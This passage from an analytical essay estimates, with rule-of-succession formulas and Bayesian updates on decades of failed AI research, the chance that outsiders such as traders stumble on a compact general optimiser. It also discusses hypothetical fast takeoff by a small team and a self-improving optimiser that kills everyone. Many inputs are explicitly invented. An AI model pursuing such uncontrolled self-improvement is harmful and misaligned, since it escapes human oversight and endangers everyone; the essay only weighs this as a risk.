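Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to cut time into ever smaller pieces. If the seismologists divide the decade into *k* trials, the chance of another decade without an earthquake is (*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 1), which gets closer and closer to 1/2 as *k* grows. In general, after a time *T* without a success, the chance of one within a further time *t* is

*t* / (*T* + *t*)

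The units cancel, so measuring time in days or decades gives the same answer. For general AI, with *T* at 64 years and *t* at 16, the estimate is 16/80, or 20%.

That is almost the same as the original figure from Laplace's rule. This fits a calculation by the forum reader who suspected double counting, which showed that switching from years to days hardly changes the forecast once several decades have passed. Davidson agreed, but replied that this happens only after the point when the rule predicts that general AI should already exist. The unit matters most early on, when there have been few failures.

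The new formula therefore fixes the problem of units but is still optimistic. It gives a 50% chance that the remaining wait will be no longer than the time people have already waited. Davidson gave the example of somebody who sees a month-old building and expects it to last about another month. Most buildings last much longer, and anybody who knows this should take it into account. Sevilla and Erdil accept the point. They recommend their formula as a quick rule of thumb, say it will do poorly where success probably takes a long time, and call Davidson's approach a solid choice when a forecaster has information about similar cases.

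Davidson avoided the problem of units by choosing the trial and its first-trial probability together. If he wants a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, he can use trials of a year or a month, because he gives a shorter trial a smaller probability, but he still has to choose the 10%.

### From specialists to outsiders

Davidson did not estimate the chance that a non-specialist finds a general optimiser by accident, but we can adapt his method to do so. Years are a poor unit for this, because the argument depends on how many people are doing narrow work. A better one is the researcher-year, one specialist working for one year. Let

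- *N* be the number of specialist researcher-years that have failed so far;
- *b* be the *prior weight*, the number of researcher-years in which a find seemed as likely as not before anyone had tried;
- *M* be the future work by outsiders, converted into the specialist years it is worth.

The chance that the outsiders succeed is then

*M* / (*b* + *N* + *M*)

This has the same form as Sevilla and Erdil's formula, with *b* added to the failures. The prior weight works like failed research done before the count began. In a letter in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Richard Browne discusses a version of the rule of three with the same adjustment, 3/(*n* + *b*), which he credits to Jovanovic and Levy.

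All the inputs below are invented. Say specialists have spent 200,000 researcher-years without success, and the prior weight is 300,000. Over the next decade, 100,000 outsiders tune forecasts, routes and schedules, for a total of a million outsider-years. The last input is how much an outsider's year counts compared with a specialist's.

| One outsider-year is worth | Effective years, *M* | Chance of a find |
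|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 of a specialist-year | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1/100 of a specialist-year | 10,000 | 2% |
| 1/10 of a specialist-year | 100,000 | 17% |

For the middle row, Jovanovic and Levy's version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/500,000 per effective year, or about 6% over 10,000 effective years. This is three times the best estimate.

The formula also assumes that a general optimiser exists, so each figure has to be multiplied by the chance that it does. If that chance is 20%, the figure invented earlier, the middle row falls from 2% to 0.4%. The failures are also a reason to lower the 20%.

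### The weight of an outsider's year

A better count of specialists' failures is hard to get, since Davidson's sources range from 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019 to an estimate of 200,000 researchers in the technology industry in 2017. The next table shows how much such a count would help.

| One outsider-year is worth | No past failures | 200,000 failed years | 2 million failed years |
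|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 1/100 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 1/10 | 25% | 17% | 4.2% |

Raising the number of failures from 200,000 to 2 million divides the estimate by four or five, but moving from the top row to the bottom multiplies it by at least 75 in every column.

Specialists' failures show how hard the optimiser is to find for people who know the field and are looking for it, but no number of them can show which row is right. The specialists would have failed just as often whether an outsider's year is worth a tenth of a specialist's or a thousandth. A sceptic who cites decades of failed AI research to conclude that outsiders have no chance is therefore assuming a low weight for outsiders' years, which the failures don't support.

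The outsiders' own record does provide some evidence. Suppose that outsiders have already put in 5 million years of narrow work without a find (another invented figure), and that a forecaster starts out thinking the three weights equally likely. If the weight were 1/10, those years would have been worth 500,000 specialist-years, and so many failures would be fairly surprising. If it were 1/1,000, they would have been worth only 5,000, and nobody should be surprised. Updating on the outsiders' failures changes the odds as follows:

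- a weight of 1/10 falls from 33% to 21%;
- a weight of 1/100 rises from 33% to 38%;
- a weight of 1/1,000 rises from 33% to 41%.

The averaged chance of a find in the next decade drops from 6.3% to 2.7%. After 5 million failed years, the highest weight still has about one chance in five and supplies most of the 2.7%.

A lack of known successes among outsiders may also be less informative than a lack among specialists, because someone who found an optimiser without recognising it would have left no record. Another forum commenter argued that people can't learn anything from the absence of an early and highly dangerous general AI, because they might not have survived one. This selection effect also applies to accidental discoveries.

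Davidson would have objected to the formula itself. He considered counting each researcher-year as a trial and called the result "not reasonable", because it implies great confidence about roughly how much work the discovery needs. If the number of researchers keeps growing exponentially, that method puts nearly all the probability within a few decades. He therefore defined a trial as a 1% increase in total effort, which allows the work needed to lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude. Adding 10,000 effective years to 200,000 is a 5% increase, or about five trials. He initially gave each doubling of total effort about a 6% chance of producing general AI. If we borrow that figure for the optimiser, a 5% increase has about a 0.4% chance of success before allowing for the failures, compared with 2% from the simpler formula. The weight given to an outsider-year matters just as much. The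 chance is 3.5% with a weight of 1/10 and 0.04% with a weight of 1/1,000.

### Do AI agents add trials?

All these calculations are in human years, but AI agents now do a growing share of the programming and testing. If an agent spends the night trying variations of a wheat forecast for a trader, that seems to count as an extra trial, because the trader's goal is still narrow. An agent told to look for better learning algorithms doesn't count, even if a trading firm runs it, because the search is deliberate.

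One way to include agents is to multiply the outsiders' years by the gain in productivity. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected in 2026 range from 1.4 to 4 times. Starting from the middle weight, with 10,000 effective years and a 2% chance, the chance rises to 2.7% with a gain of 1.4, 3.8% with a gain of 2, and 7.4% with a gain of 4. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and people who write code four times as fast don't necessarily have four times as many new ideas.

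Specialists have the same agents, and they may find the optimiser first. If they put in *S* researcher-years over the same decade, the chance that an outsider gets there before them is

*M* / (*b* + *N* + *S* + *M*)

With an invented *S* of 500,000, the probability of an accidental discovery is about 1% without agents. It rises to 3.8% if agents make only the outsiders four times as productive, but to just 1.6% if they make the specialists four times as productive too. As long as agents help both groups equally, the probability can't exceed the outsiders' share of the total effort, which here is 10,000 out of 510,000, or 2%. Such agents make a discovery of some kind more likely without making an accidental one much more likely.

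Counting runs can also overstate the number of independent trials. A thousand copies of one model, working on the same code with the same instructions, will tend to try similar changes. If they produce only ten different approaches, they are closer to ten trials than a thousand. Similarly, the share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months, which shows that agents are doing much more work, but not how much of that work is new. That growth also took place inside a specialist laboratory.

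Agents probably affect the estimate most by increasing the weight given to an outsider's year of work. A trader who knows little about machine learning can now use a model trained on most of what specialists have published, and it may suggest a technique he has never heard of. If that raised the value of his year from 1/100 to 1/10 of a specialist's, the chance of a find would rise from 2% to 17%, a bigger change than any of the productivity figures produces. But a model that can suggest the technique may also be able to identify what he has found, which would make him less likely to leave it running over the weekend without knowing what it was.

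## How much decades of failed AI research show

The formulas for estimating a rate give full weight to every failed year, which assumes that a good algorithm would have looked good to the first person who tried it. Sceptics about accidental discovery usually assume this too. One forum commenter argued that nobody was going to hack an AI together in a basement, because if an algorithm for general intelligence were simple enough for one person to understand, fifty years of AI research would probably have produced it already.

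This argument is stronger than the general point that AI research has failed, because it concerns exactly the kind of algorithm the wheat story requires. Thousands of trained people had a strong incentive to look for a short program that one person could write, because finding it would have made them rich and famous. The commenter accepted that a lack of results isn't proof, but called it reasonably strong evidence. The commenter already thought it very unlikely that such a simple algorithm could produce general intelligence, and with this evidence added, judged the probability "utterly negligible".

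That conclusion depends only partly on the record of failures. The rest comes from what one believed beforehand, so someone who starts with a more open mind has to work out how much the failures alone should change her view.

### How far failure should lower the probability

Failure counts against an easy discovery only as far as an easy discovery would have shown itself. In terms of odds,

odds of "easy" after the failures = odds before × (chance of the failures if easy) / (chance of the failures if hard)

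Suppose a compact general optimiser exists, and specialists have a 30% chance of finding it each decade if it is easy to find, but a 1% chance if it is hard. These numbers are invented. The probability of seven failed decades, from 1956 to 2026, is about 8% (0.7^7) if it is easy to find and about 93% (0.99^7) if it is hard. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now think there is about an 8% chance that it is easy to find.

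We can add a third possibility, that no such optimiser exists, in which case failure was certain. If all three start at a third, "easy" falls to 4%, "hard" rises to 46% and "doesn't exist" rises to 50%. The chance that the optimiser exists falls only from 67% to 50%, so the record is much stronger evidence against premise 2, that people working on narrow goals can reach the optimiser, than against premise 1, that it exists.

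Everything depends on the 30%, though. If an easy algorithm would have gone unnoticed for most of the period, the failures show much less.

### Computers that were too weak

A correct algorithm can look useless on a computer that is too slow for it. As Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1*, the backward pass that now trains neural networks dates from 1970, but deep learning (training networks with many layers) was still a minor field in 2012.

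One commenter on the essay put a price on the problem. A human brain may perform very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. In 2025 that much computing cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years, which is a factor of 6.7. If prices had fallen at the same rate in the past, which is only a rough guide, the cost in 2010 would have been

$200,000 × 6.7^3 ≈ $60 million

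and in 1995 about $18 billion. That pays for one attempt, and first attempts usually fail. If a brain-like algorithm needs a lifetime's worth of computing before it does anything impressive, hardly anybody could have tested one before the last decade. With only that decade counted, the probability of "easy" falls from 50% to 41% instead of 8%.

This discount applies only to algorithms that need a lot of computing, so it helps the trader's case less than it seems to, because his algorithm has to run on a small firm's machines. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, a fifteenth of the lifetime figure. On the same extrapolation, that would have cost about $4 million in 2010, which a large company could easily have paid. The big laboratories have had enough computing for an optimiser that runs on an ordinary PC for much longer, so their failure to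 find one is evidence against it that needs almost no discount. The discount is largest for an algorithm that a trading firm can just afford to run now and that researchers could not afford until recently.

Other commenters thought the computing requirement might be far higher. One asked why a lifetime's worth should be enough, when evolution used vastly more computing and had much more data. The first commenter gave some weight to both figures, but less to evolution's because evolution is so inefficient. They put the chance of general AI within a decade at around 20%, even if progress in language models stalled. Another commenter suspected that the real limit is how fast chips can move data, and cited an AI model's estimate, which they had not checked, that matching one brain would take 5,000 modern chips. If the requirement is that high, nearly all the failed attempts had too little computing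 to succeed, and the trader would too.

Davidson's later start date of 2000 made little difference to his forecast because he began with such a low probability.

### Attempts that were not independent

Thousands of researchers don't make thousands of separate attempts if most of them try the same few ideas. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gave a recent example. Several rivals to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, perform about as well as it does. The commenter concluded that all these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from making systems bigger. Someone replied that the bottleneck could come from the overall approach. If so, the rival designs are closer to one attempt than to several.

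Suppose there is a 40% chance that an easy algorithm lies outside everything the field considers sensible, so that specialists would never try it. The chance of seven failed decades if the algorithm is easy is then

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.08 ≈ 0.45

and the probability of "easy" falls from 50% to about 33%. Further failures add little. Since the chance of failure can't go below 40%, the probability of "easy" can't go below 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, even if the field fails for another thousand years.

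But 40% seems high, because researchers have changed their minds more than once about which approaches are sensible. Lenat's generation wrote rules of thumb by hand, the current one trains neural networks, and others have tried simulated evolution and program search. A blind spot would have to lie outside all of this work and still be somewhere a trader would look.

### Places specialists did not look

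In the thread about basements, someone replied that people have hardly exhausted even the likely parts of the space of algorithms they can understand, and that people took a long time to work out how some circuits designed by simulated evolution add numbers. A working optimiser could be as unfamiliar as those circuits.

Failing to find something in one place makes the other places relatively more likely, as with the keys in the desk drawers. Suppose there is a 45% chance that the optimiser is somewhere specialists look, a 5% chance that it is somewhere only outsiders look, and a 50% chance that it doesn't exist. The specialists then search their part and find nothing, though they would have had a 90% chance of finding the optimiser if it were there.

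| Where the optimiser is | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Where specialists look | 45% | 8% |
| Where only outsiders look | 5% | 8% |
| Nowhere | 50% | 84% |

The specialists' failure raises the probability in the middle row from 5% to just over 8%, even though it lowers the probability that the optimiser exists from 50% to 16%. This is slightly encouraging for someone who really does look elsewhere. But the trader uses much the same tools as the specialists, so most of his search is in the first row, where their failure makes success much less likely.

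### The anthropic shadow

Suppose that finding a self-improving optimiser by accident would quickly kill everyone on Earth. Nobody would then be alive to look back on such a find, however likely it had been, so the fact that nobody has found one may seem worthless as evidence.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made this argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of histories that leave no one to observe them. They concluded that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk from events that can wipe out observers, and that such estimates deserve no confidence for events certain to extinguish humanity.

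In their example, each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each one. A period therefore has a 50% chance of being quiet and a 5% chance (50% × 10%) of having an eruption that people survive. Survivors will find eruptions in about 5/55, or 1 in 11, of their past periods, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but says that it leaves out a piece of evidence, namely that humanity has survived at all. Suppose people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption. We can compare a true rate of 1/2 with a true rate of 1/11:

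- Humanity had a 39% chance of surviving all 11 periods at the low rate, but only a 0.14% chance at the high rate. Survival therefore favours the low rate by about 280 to 1.
- Among histories in which humanity survives, exactly one eruption is more common at the high rate. That favours the high rate by about 4 to 1.
- Together, the evidence favours the low rate by about 72 to 1.

The rate that best fits the whole record is 1/11, the frequency people observed. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues concentrated on the second effect and neglected the first.

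Thomas also uses an analogy to explain why the opposite view is tempting. A woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than that. Her catch is no evidence about small fish, since the net couldn't have caught any. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Thomas thinks people's survival is like the second case, because it is itself evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

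Thomas adds an observer on Mars, who would have survived even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth. She sees from the Earth's record that people are still alive there, and sensibly concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth has the same evidence, except that she knows she is on Earth rather than Mars, so Thomas sees no reason for her to conclude otherwise.

He acknowledges that his reply relies on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Another critique, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that the ordinary way of estimating risk is probably fine, but adds that its own argument could be wrong, since many smart people accept the shadow argument.

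If Thomas is right, seventy years without a fatal discovery is evidence that the yearly risk was low. The chance of such a record is about 3% if the yearly chance of a fatal discovery is 5%, and about 93% if it is 0.1%, so the record favours the lower figure by about 34 to 1. However, this assumes that the yearly chance stayed the same, and an accidental find has probably become more likely as tools have improved. The lack of a fatal discovery in the 1960s is therefore weak evidence about the risk in 2026, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow.

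### "Someone would have already found it"

Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated the speed of AI progress with Yudkowsky in 2021. Christiano doubted that a neglected insight would suddenly transform AI, because making something valuable generally takes a lot of work and more valuable fields attract more people. Once many people have searched a field, small ideas with a big effect become rare. He thought the Wright brothers could get ahead because the first aeroplanes were worth so little that few others were working on them.

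Another participant in those discussions objected that even in a perfectly efficient market, investors can't act on a discovery that nobody has made, and that the difficulty of making it depends on the facts about intelligence, whatever investors want. The reply was that if discoveries in other fields hardly ever have a large immediate effect, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it, and that reason may well apply to AI. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a guide to the debate, says the participants tended to talk past each other.

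In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. But he lists a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat in 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

The suitcase and the bat are weak counterexamples, because no large research field had spent decades trying to improve either. Bitcoin is a better one, and Yudkowsky asked in 2021 where to find an earlier currency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. But Bitcoin was also a deliberate attempt to create digital money. People could produce nuclear chain reactions only after advances in nuclear physics, and Byrnes suggests that AI may similarly depend on some missing piece of understanding.

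He also compares the simple core of intelligence to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody has proved it, despite a million-dollar prize, but a proof could still be short and elegant. Similarly, researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework.

These examples support premise 1 but undermine much of premise 2. They show that something simple can stay hidden from experts for a long time, but only because it is hard to find, which also makes a wheat trader unlikely to find it by accident while tuning his forecasts. Yudkowsky accepted a similar point in 2021, when he said he expected general AI to come from a project that was trying to build it, because building it on purpose is easier than by accident.

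Several commenters on Byrnes's essay argued that people would notice a discovery before it was complete. One expected people to build a weaker version of any new kind of AI first, and perhaps combine it with language models. Another pointed out that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so if the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, a program with only some of them should already do something worthwhile. Someone replied that a person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually.

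The steam-engine reply applies to researchers who copy the brain. The trader's program is more like evolution, since it keeps only changes that improve a score. It would probably pass through useful intermediate versions on the way to a general optimiser, and specialists running similar searches would have had many chances to notice such versions. The specialists' failure is therefore stronger evidence against the trader's kind of discovery than against Byrnes's.

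One of the commenters gave about a 3% chance that, before a larger group had built powerful AI, a small team with less computing power than 32 high-end AI chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. This estimate assumes that governments or companies don't hold back the larger groups for long. The 3% includes teams that are trying to build such a system, so the chance of a team doing it by accident must be lower.

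The same commenter treated the huge investment in AI as evidence of about 2 to 1 against the small-team view, because the rival view had predicted it. That would lower someone's confidence in the small-team view from 50% to 33%, but from 90% only to 82%.

### Is the record still one of failure?

The comment about fifty years of failed research predates today's language models. Such models have since solved open problems in mathematics, and Anthropic's engineers say one has made them much more productive. Anyone who had predicted from those fifty years that large companies would also fail to build broadly capable AI would have been wrong.

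Byrnes denies that language models are general AI. His 2025 test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He thought existing systems were nowhere near passing this test and that language models would never pass it. Very few people could pass it on their own, but he points out that groups of people can.

Some of his readers disagree. One complained that people dismiss deep learning as a hack because they expect the core of intelligence to look simpler, even though the known recipe is already very simple. Another gave language models about a 65% chance of being the main route to general AI if it arrives before 2035, and could not imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

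The choice changes the result of the calculation with two hypotheses. If all seven decades count as failures, the probability of "easy" drops from 50% to 8%. If language models count as a success in the seventh decade, it rises to 79%. This is because the chance of six failures followed by a success is 0.7^6 × 0.3, or about 3.5%, if the discovery is easy, and 0.99^6 × 0.01, or about 0.9%, if it is hard.

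But the 79% applies to a different discovery. Specialist companies built these systems on purpose, with very large amounts of computing. At the 2025 price, the 2 × 10^25 operations of GPT-4's training would cost about $13 million, not counting the earlier experiments. Their success is good evidence that large projects can find some route to broad abilities, but hardly any evidence that six traders could write a general optimiser and run it over a weekend. Nobody is known to have done that even deliberately.

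Researchers have still not found an optimiser that small, and the latest failures count the most. The computing that trained GPT-4 would have been enough for about 67 attempts, each using as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, so weak computers no longer explain why the big laboratories have failed. The remaining explanation is that most of them used their computing to build larger language models, and may have used little of it to look for anything smaller.
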